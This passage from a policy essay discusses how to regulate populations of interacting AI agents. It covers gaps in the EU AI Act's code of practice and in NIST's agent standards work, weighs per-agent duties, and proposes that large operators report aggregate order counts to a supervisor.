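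The code of practice for general-purpose models goes a little further. *The EU AI Act Is Not Ready for Agents*, also from Tech Policy Press, says the code acknowledges risks that arise only when agents interact, even if no single output is harmful, but gives no guidance on mitigating them. CERNAI (2026) finds that the code's remedies, such as filtering training data and monitoring inputs and outputs, suit tools that answer a prompt and then stop. The critics are therefore right that a method is missing, but not that the model is the only unit the Act regulates.

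Hacker and Holweg, in *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*, propose shifting oversight to the orchestration layer, where agents interact across different systems. This would work well for a fleet with one operator, who could be required to keep the records an auditor needs. It would help less with ten companies whose agents affect one another only through shared suppliers.

US standards work hasn't filled the gap either. ExecutiveGov reports that NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative has three priorities: industry-led standards, open protocols, and research on agents' security and identity. *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026), NIST's overview from March, describes tests of models' capabilities, national-security risks and agents' resistance to attack. These tests are useful, and a common system of agent identities would make it easier to combine records from different firms.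 But none of this work provides a procedure for testing a population, so for now an auditor has to write one.

### The case for per-agent duties

Some people would prefer the law to regulate only individual agents and the companies responsible for them. A rule against buying from unapproved suppliers is easy to understand and to check against a company's order log. A company controls its own agents but not its rivals', so it seems unfair to penalise it when everyone's combined orders from supplier A are too high. A collective limit could also push agents towards a worse supplier to stay under it.

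The resources needed for data collection also support this position. The FSB found that they are considerable for both firms and authorities, and the authorities it interviewed preferred to rely on existing, technology-neutral rules unless AI-specific ones became necessary. Even Bariach and Law, who want more attention to whole populations, accept that safer individual agents make a safer population more likely.

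These are good reasons to keep per-agent duties and to base penalties on them. But such duties don't solve the ten-company problem, where every order is lawful and every company stays within its own policy. A duty to provide information would avoid most of the objections. Large operators could keep comparable records and report a few counts to a supervisor, without being liable for the total. This would cost far less than continuous surveillance, and small firms could be exempt.

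The supervisor would still have to decide what to do if the total looked dangerous. It could warn the companies, ask supplier A to hold more stock, or test how quickly the ten fleets could switch to another supplier. A warning would need care, because if all ten fleets responded by moving to supplier B, the companies would be no better off.
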